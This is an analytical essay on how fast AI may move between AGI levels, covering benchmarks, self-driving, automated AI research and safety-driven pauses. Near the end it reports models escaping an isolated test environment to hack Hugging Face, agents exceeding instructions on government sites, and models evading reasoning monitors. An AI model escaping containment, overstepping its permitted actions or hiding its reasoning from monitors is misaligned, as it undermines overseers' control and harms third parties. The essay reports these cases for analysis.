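On the single task of chess, machines took about 49 years to cross the human range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A 1957 program had an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, and in 2006 Rybka passed the highest human rating. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match didn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

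Grace (2020) found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the crossing took more than 30 years. Korzekwa (2020) compared programs for the video game StarCraft, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers sorting photographs into categories. The figures for science questions come from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
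|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Sorting photographs | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| PhD-level science questions | well below experts, late 2023 | above experts | about 1 |

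These totals don't show whether the upper part of the range took longer than the lower part. In chess it probably didn't. An average player has a rating of about 1500, a professional about 2200, and the highest human rating on record is 2882, so each step is about 700 points. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when they were far beyond any human. AI Impacts warns that the earliest ratings are unreliable, but there is no sign of a slowdown near the top.

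In Go, programs progressed much faster through the upper levels than the lower ones. They took at least 24 years to get from beginner to strong amateur, a level Zen had reached by 2011. Six years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best player in the world. AlphaGo used deep neural networks, which earlier Go programs had not, so this is an example of a new method shortening the later steps.

Recent crossings have been quicker still. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below them to their level or above in one to two years. The finding excludes tasks on which AI is still below experts, so it can't be used to predict how long those will take. But if progress on them is as fast once it starts, the last ability to reach the median will pass the 99th percentile soon afterwards, and Expert and Exceptional AGI will closely follow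 Competent AGI.

### Mathematics before general competence

The premise that higher levels require harder skills assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. In 2026, AI succeeded at some very hard mathematics before it could do work that people find easier. It helped to solve Navier–Stokes, a problem that had defeated the best mathematicians, while it still failed most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. 80,000 Hours reports that in October AI solved hundreds of important problems in mathematics, many of them decades old, but that it isn't as close to human level in most other subjects. AI can still forget instructions from a week earlier, which a person who could do such mathematics would remember.

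When General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included eight tests that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as simple visual puzzles, its method rated average people as more capable than domain experts. This was partly because few experts had taken those tests. The lab removed the eight tests from its main analysis, so its finding of two similar steps and a long one applies only to subjects where people and AI find roughly the same things difficult.

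Within one subject, AI has mostly managed easier work before harder work. It could do school mathematics before Olympiad problems, and Olympiad problems before research. It still fails at most research problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI's October release contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had attempted about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, which gives a success rate of about 9%. On Epoch AI's separate list of 50 unsolved problems, AI had solved six by September.

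So harder skills came later, but the waits for them didn't get longer. If the waits were getting longer, AI should take longer to master harder tests than easier ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has taken only months to master tests that their designers expected to remain difficult for years. The best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. This evidence is strongest for questions with definite answers, because nearly all of these tests consist of such questions.

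### Teachers, feedback and the cost of ideas

An AI that learns from human examples or human grading may be harder to improve at the higher levels because fewer people can teach it. Suppose 10,000 people have a certain skill. When a system reaches the median, 5,000 of them are still better than it and can correct its mistakes or write better examples. At the 90th percentile, 1,000 are better, at the 99th only 100 are, and once it passes the best person, nobody is. The experts who can still teach it at the higher levels are also the busiest and most expensive.

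A shortage of teachers matters much less where a computer can check the result. Later in 2017, DeepMind trained a new version of AlphaGo entirely on games against itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top player. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program didn't need a stronger teacher. Similarly, 80,000 Hours describes how a developer can give a model 100,000 math problems, keep only the attempts that reached the right answer and train the next model on them. That model can then solve harder problems, and its solutions become training examples for the model after it.

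Most jobs have no equivalent of a final score. Machine-learning researchers, for example, have to coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. 80,000 Hours expects reinforcement learning to work in such jobs too, but to need more time and computing power.

Slow feedback would delay Competent AGI as well as the levels above it. It would make the later waits longer than the first only if expert work is harder to check than median work, which seems likely in many jobs. A supervisor can usually tell whether a junior lawyer has found the relevant cases, but may never learn whether a senior lawyer was right to settle, because nobody sees how the trial would have gone. People with median skill may also fail to recognise work at the 99th percentile, and a model trained on their ratings will then learn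 to produce work they rate highly instead of work at that level.

New ideas also take more research effort over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided the rate of progress in various fields by the number of researchers working on it. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate.

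This is good evidence that progress takes more research effort as a field advances. It is much weaker evidence for longer waits, because the chip industry hired enough researchers to keep chip density doubling about every two years for the whole period. AI companies have been hiring far faster. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold in about four years, while the chip industry took over four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. Once AI companies' hiring slows, the growing effort needed for new ideas will start to lengthen the waits between levels, unless AI takes over much of the research.

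### The cost of each added nine

Engineers describe reliability in "nines". A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each added nine means removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures. People often give this as a reason to expect slow progress as reliability nears 100%, since the easy failures are fixed first and the rest are rare and varied.

METR's success curve can be used to estimate how long each added nine of reliability takes. On that curve, with β at about 0.6, going from 50% to 90% success on a task of fixed length takes 3.7 doublings of the time horizon. Going from 90% to 99% takes 4.0, and from 99% to 99.9% takes 3.9. Each nine therefore takes a little over a year at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or a little over two years at the old rate of seven months. Since each nine takes about as long as the last, the need for more reliability doesn't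 by itself make each wait longer than the one before.

The estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape at success rates METR hasn't tested. Rare failures are also harder to find. To see ten failures, a developer needs about 100 attempts at 90% reliability, 1,000 at 99% and 10,000 at 99.9%. A computer can run 10,000 attempts overnight if they are small programs, but collecting the failures may take longer than fixing them if each attempt is a month of managing a project or an hour of driving on public roads.

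### The levels of driving automation

Driving automation had numbered levels long before AGI did, and Morris and colleagues cite them as a precedent for their own. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The table omits levels 0 and 1. The table's definitions and Waymo's dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group.

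| Driving level | What the car can do | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | steers and controls its speed while a driver watches the road at all times | by 2015, with Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | drives itself in specified conditions, with a person ready to take over when asked | 2021, from Honda in Japan |
| 4 | drives itself without supervision, under certain conditions | 2020, from Waymo in Phoenix |
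| 5 | drives itself in all conditions | does not exist |

A higher level of driving automation isn't always harder to build. Waymo opened its Level 4 service a few months before Honda offered a Level 3 car, and Level 3 cars are still very rare. A Level 3 car has to hand control to someone who may have stopped paying attention, a problem that a Level 4 car avoids.

The wait for Level 5 fits the claim of longer waits much better. Level 4 came about five years after Level 2, and Level 5 hasn't come in the six years since. Most of the difficulty is in driving in a wider range of conditions, because Waymo's cars already drive very safely where they are allowed to. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries. The result varied by city,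 from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's own estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over about 271 million miles. An 82% reduction implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or about one every 264,000 miles compared with one every 1.5 million. That is an improvement of roughly three-quarters of a nine.

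A researcher would have to compare Waymo with individual drivers to place it on the DeepMind scale. A comparison with the average human crash rate doesn't show that Waymo drives better than 82% of people, or that it has reached any other percentile. Drunk, tired and reckless drivers cause a large share of human crashes, so the median driver is safer than the average suggests.

Roadworks on freeways have been much harder for Waymo. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars and stopped its freeway service after cars entered closed construction zones in more than a dozen incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Incidents continued after the service resumed. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California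 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The ban is a legal delay, but a gap in ability caused it, since nearly any licensed driver can recognise a closed lane. A system that is several times safer than people on average can still be worse than most of them in a particular situation, and such situations are too rare for developers to collect examples quickly.

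Progress in self-driving looks likely to be slower than progress through the DeepMind levels, because driving is physical work, mistakes can kill people, and Level 5 requires driving in *all* conditions. Expert and Exceptional AGI require a high standard on *most* tasks, so a system could have weaknesses like Waymo's trouble with roadworks and still qualify. The comparison becomes closer as "most" approaches "all". It is closest for tasks such as running a project or treating a patient, where a single rare failure can ruin otherwise excellent work. On those tasks, AI could match the median professional in ordinary cases, and its developers could then spend years on the exceptions, as Waymo has since 2020.

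## AI that speeds up AI research

A harder level may not take longer to reach if AI does much of the work. I. J. Good, whose early forecasts of machine intelligence failed, made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

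Good's machine is already at the top of the DeepMind scale, so his version has little bearing on the waits between Level 2 and Level 5. In the modern version, an AI that is good at AI research can speed up progress even if it is poor at law or design. Much of AI research is programming and experiments with measurable results, which current systems do well. Systems near Level 2 or 3 could therefore help build the higher levels sooner. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

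### When progress accelerates

AI research needs labour to think of ideas and write code, and computing power to run experiments. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and AI does all the labour. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research input doubles. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.

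Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but research also goes twice as fast. The time it takes, as a multiple of the time for the previous doubling, is

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1. The table shows one example of each, both starting with a doubling that takes six months.

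| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if *r* = 2 | Months if *r* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 24.0 |
| All five | 17 | 67 |

If each step up the DeepMind scale takes five doublings and *r* is 2, the first step takes 17 months and the next takes three months, which contradicts the interval claim. If *r* is instead two-thirds, the first step takes more than five years and the next takes about 32, which is consistent with the claim.

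Neither pattern would last. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Developers also keep adding chips, which prevents the long slowdown. Suppose *r* is two-thirds, chips double once a year and software doubles *s* times a year. Research input then doubles 1 + *s* times a year, and *s* must equal two-thirds of that, so software would settle at two doublings a year. Equal steps would then take equally long until chip growth slowed.

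The model also assumes that AI does all the research. Today it does only part, so the relevant evidence is how much AI speeds up the people who build it.

### Trials with programmers

Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure this. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher.

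In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant, who works on the software behind the LessWrong forum, described losing time to two easily fixed problems. The developer hadn't known how to make the program ring a bell when the AI finished, and had to keep correcting the same small violations of the project's coding style.

The AI in this trial is now far out of date, but the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured still matters because much of the later evidence comes from people's own estimates.

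METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and this bias will grow as AI improves.

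### Staff estimates and code output at Anthropic

The people whose speed matters most for AI progress work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

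There are good reasons to discount it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Working faster also doesn't always produce proportionally more value. For example, a researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take hasn't learned ten times as much. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that it handles quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped.

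Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside party survey the staff instead. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, privately estimated the gain in AI research labour at 1.7x, according to Lifland and colleagues.

Code output can be counted without relying on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80% of the company's new code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

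Kwa tried to estimate how much research output rises when researchers produce more code. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of the researcher's time. If coding took half the time before AI, and code has increased eightfold while other work has stayed the same, output has risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

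An eightfold rise in code output means that researchers find at least some of the extra code worth having, unless they write it for fun or out of habit. Kwa argues that if other work limited research so strictly that extra code was useless, researchers would have had no reason to write so much of it. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each originally took half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code.

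AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this, and for AI helping more with less important code, lowers Kwa's result to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is 2.5, and he says some of his METR colleagues disagree with it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

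The speed at which models improve is a more direct measure. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, based on 11 weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

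The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

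The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. A lasting acceleration becomes the better explanation when the unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But according to Bot Mutiny, AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

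Readers can't check the case for these conclusions. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR received no compensation beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

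Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) observes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complicated real-world work.

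Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. By Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, so doubling the pace would mean 2,500-fold growth a year (50 × 50). If compute still grew only fivefold, software would have to improve 500-fold a year instead of tenfold, which is 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

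Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, or 7.3 times for the figures above. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that labour would need to increase perhaps tenfold today. Anthropic staff informally report a labour gain of about twelvefold.

Kwa's central estimate in July was only 2.5. By the same reasoning, that would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range. Part of the difference may be real, because Kwa counted only help with code and newer models have since appeared. But the estimates for labour differ by a factor of four, so the doubling is quite uncertain.

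Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic agrees that the threshold applies, but because of what it expects from future models, not what it has observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it.

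### Forecasts from the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built a model that uses such evidence to forecast dates. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is narrower than Competent AGI. The table shows the median dates of the project's three forecasters, taken from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and from Lifland and colleagues in August.

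| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The forecasters are much less certain than the medians suggest. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

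The April change came mostly from faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. In August the forecasters added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the second because it is hard to say what time horizon an automated coder would have.

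In its simplest form, the programming method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2x and estimated that this quantity doubles every five months and that an automated coder will exist when the speed-up reaches 20x. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier, partly because he expects the growth to accelerate.

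If the five-month doubling time is right, the choice of survey or trial changes the forecast date for the automated coder less than one might expect. Starting from the 4x speed-up in Anthropic's poll would bring the date forward to September 2027. Even starting from the 1.04x that METR found among its new developers would delay it by only about two years, to spring 2030. But the estimate of the doubling time also relies mainly on employee surveys. It would be too short if the bias in employees' answers were growing, though a constant bias would hardly affect it.

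METR's November assessment changed the forecasts more than anything else that year. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, which would almost certainly mean an automated coder by then too.

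They tried several methods and got different dates for that milestone. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7x gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent pace of progress, without further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by staff gave mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If the undisclosed evidence behind METR's estimate misled METR, most of these dates are too early.

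The forecasters also give dates for "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, making it at least Exceptional AGI and not far from ASI. In November they gave a 35–65% chance that it would arrive before 2028. By their own dates, that is within about a year of the automated coder. Their earlier estimates allowed more time. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, going from full automation of coding to superintelligence would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

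All these dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing the work down. If they are roughly right, the forecast of longer waits for the levels above Competent AGI is wrong. The step from Level 1 in September 2023 to Level 2 will have taken at least two years on any reasonable reading, and AI would then pass through both Levels 3 and 4 in about the same time or less. Automated research could also start before Competent AGI exists, which would bring Level 2 forward too.

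### Computing power and diminishing returns

The most common objection is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and adding AI researchers doesn't add the chips to run those experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour raised to the power of 0.55 times compute raised to the power of 0.45. With compute fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research only 1.8-fold, and doubling the speed requires making them 3.5 times as productive.

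This also raises the value of *r* needed for progress to accelerate. Suppose better software doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run but doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. Research input then rises by 2^0.55, or 46%, instead of doubling. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. If *r* were 2, each doubling of efficiency would still take 97% as long as the one before.

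One reply is that better software reduces the compute needed for many experiments, since a developer can train a test model of the same quality with less. This helps with small experiments, but it helps less when researchers need to test an idea at full scale, because the scale of the best models keeps growing.

Another reply is that compute is growing anyway. If it triples each year, Greenblatt's rule implies that research speeds up about 1.6-fold a year even without extra labour. Chip factories may limit compute growth from around 2029, which would lower the speedup to about 1.2-fold a year. Automated research would therefore have the greatest effect if it came in the next few years.

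METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. That would be important evidence, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Diminishing returns would be a problem even with unlimited chips, but they don't rule out acceleration. The chip industry's research effort, for example, rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with nearly five doublings of density, which makes *r* nearly 5. This figure leaves out the rising cost of factories, so it probably overstates the return on research.

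Growth rates give a rough estimate of *r* for AI software. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold in about four years, or 0.8 doublings a year. The next table uses Greenblatt's weights to combine growth in research labour with growth in compute for experiments. It assumes that research labour grew as fast as OpenAI's staff and that compute for experiments grew as fast as training compute.

| | 80,000 Hours' figures | Epoch AI's figures |
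|---|---|---|
| Doublings of compute per year | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Doublings of research input per year | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Doublings of software efficiency per year | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Implied *r* | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI's figures imply that progress accelerates even if better software doesn't let experiments use less compute, while 80,000 Hours' figures imply that it accelerates only if experiments do use less. The estimate of *r* could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since OpenAI's staff aren't all researchers and the gain from better algorithms is very uncertain. Part of that gain may have depended on larger training runs, in which case *r* would be lower on a fixed set of chips.

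If a new AI system takes months to train, it can't arrive within weeks, however quickly research produces better methods. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model to allow for the time it takes to train a new system with the improved methods, which lowered the estimated chance of very rapid progress.

### Research judgement and experience of real work

AI is much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain. But the company says large gaps remain in the models' ability to choose goals.

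Claude-based agents have also worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

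Anthropic tested judgement more directly on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Opus 4.5 gave a better answer than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, released about five months later, did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had done badly, these results don't show that the models have better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though another copy of Claude judged the answers.

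Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through great insights. Developers mostly make something larger, find out what breaks and fix it, and AI can do much of that. A simple calculation partly supports this. If judgement takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, each researcher gets ten times as much done. By Greenblatt's rule, research then goes 3.5 times as fast with the same compute. That is a large gain, but it can't keep growing unless AI also learns to choose good problems.

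Slow feedback from the real world is harder to eliminate through automation, because even thousands of AI researchers must wait a year to see how a year-long project turns out. Faster research could therefore improve AI's mathematics and programming long before it improves the weaker abilities that keep AI below Level 2 in the strict sense.

A more efficient way to learn must be possible, since people have one. Finding it is a problem in AI research, and automated researchers might solve it sooner than people would. If they did, the remaining weak areas could improve together, and Expert AGI might follow Competent AGI within months. Otherwise, even a company with superhuman AI programmers would have to wait for its systems to gain experience at work.

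## Safety, ethics and law as causes of delay

Developers can also slow down on purpose. The ethical argument for longer intervals is that AI becomes more dangerous at each level, so people will demand more proof of safety before anyone builds the next one, and that proof will take longer to produce each time.

### Risks at each level

Morris and colleagues pair their levels with different risks, though they say a more complete analysis is still needed.

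| Level | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Emerging and Competent AGI | people misuse the system, or it does tasks wrongly |
| Expert AGI | economic disruption and job losses |
| Exceptional AGI and ASI | extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators |

An Expert AGI (Level 3) probably makes fewer mistakes than a Competent one, so some risks are lower at that level. Morris and colleagues expect the worst risks at Exceptional AGI (Level 4) and above, where a system could outperform the people who supervise it. If they are right, safety concerns should lengthen the waits for Levels 4 and 5 more than the wait for Level 3.

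"Levels of AGI" links some risks to how much autonomy an AI has. People may become emotionally attached to an AI that works with them as an equal, and a fully autonomous AI could pursue the wrong goals or concentrate power in a few hands. Giving a capable system less autonomy can reduce some of these risks without delaying its construction.

The ethical argument works only if developers stop until they have proof, and if the proof takes longer to produce at each level. There is good evidence that proof is getting harder to produce. OpenAI's main way of checking its models is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer. OpenAI rewards the result and doesn't judge the reasoning, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely on this method less and less.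 Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

AI could also help produce the proof. Pachocki wants automated researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people would consider right. He adds that past advances in alignment and monitoring have usually depended on advances in AI. For example, monitoring written reasoning became possible only with reasoning models. A long halt in training could therefore slow some of the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

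### What a delay holds up

Safety concerns can delay a system's training, its release, the autonomy people give it, or its use. The DeepMind scale rates systems by what they can do, so only a delay to training directly postpones a level. The other delays can postpone later levels indirectly by reducing a developer's revenue, data or speed of research.

Delaying a release briefly costs little. Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion by 10%. Holding it back for six weeks would cost about $0.6 billion, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a week. A company that withheld its best models for years would lose customers to its rivals and have trouble paying for new chips.

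At first, though, keeping models internal could speed up research. A company that uses half its chips to serve customers could move those chips to research and double its compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research would go about 37% faster (2^0.45). Progress toward the next level would be faster until the lost revenue began to limit the company's supply of chips.

If companies release models late, or hospitals and law firms are slow to use them, developers get less of the data from real jobs that they may need to improve AI's weakest abilities. This loss of data could matter more than the loss of money. It could postpone Competent AGI in the strict sense, even if AI kept improving at mathematics and programming.

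Limits on autonomy would slow progress most inside the AI companies. If people had to check every stage of automated research, and checking took a quarter as long as the research once did, AI could make researchers at most four times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make research only about 2.1 times as fast with the same compute.

### Delays in 2026

AI companies delayed both training and releases for safety reasons in 2026. The known delays to training were short, or their length is unknown.

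| Company | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | some training of its most advanced models | unclear |
| OpenAI, September | training of its most advanced models | 11 days by one account |
| OpenAI, October | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | cancelled; its successor came two to six weeks after the planned date |
| Anthropic, date unknown | pretraining of a recent model | unknown |
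| Anthropic and OpenAI, November | release of models stronger than their public ones | continuing in late November |

OpenAI first paused training after its own models carried out a cyberattack. It had reduced the models' safeguards for an internal test of their hacking ability. During the test, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The dates of the pause are uncertain. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places it in July, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported it on 18 August. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported the same day that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

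The second pause came in September, after OpenAI found that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. According to Condon, OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, which would make the pause only six days long. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security and barred internet access before it resumed training, but did not announce the restart until 23 October.

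OpenAI expects to pause again. Two 11-day pauses a year would add about six weeks to a two-year wait, and the company could make up some of that time because new chips would keep arriving.

Safety measures also use compute that could otherwise go into making models more capable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, developers make up for a 20% overhead in about four weeks (ln 1.2 / ln 12 = 0.07 years). A constant overhead causes that delay only once, so it would have to keep rising to lengthen the wait for each successive level.

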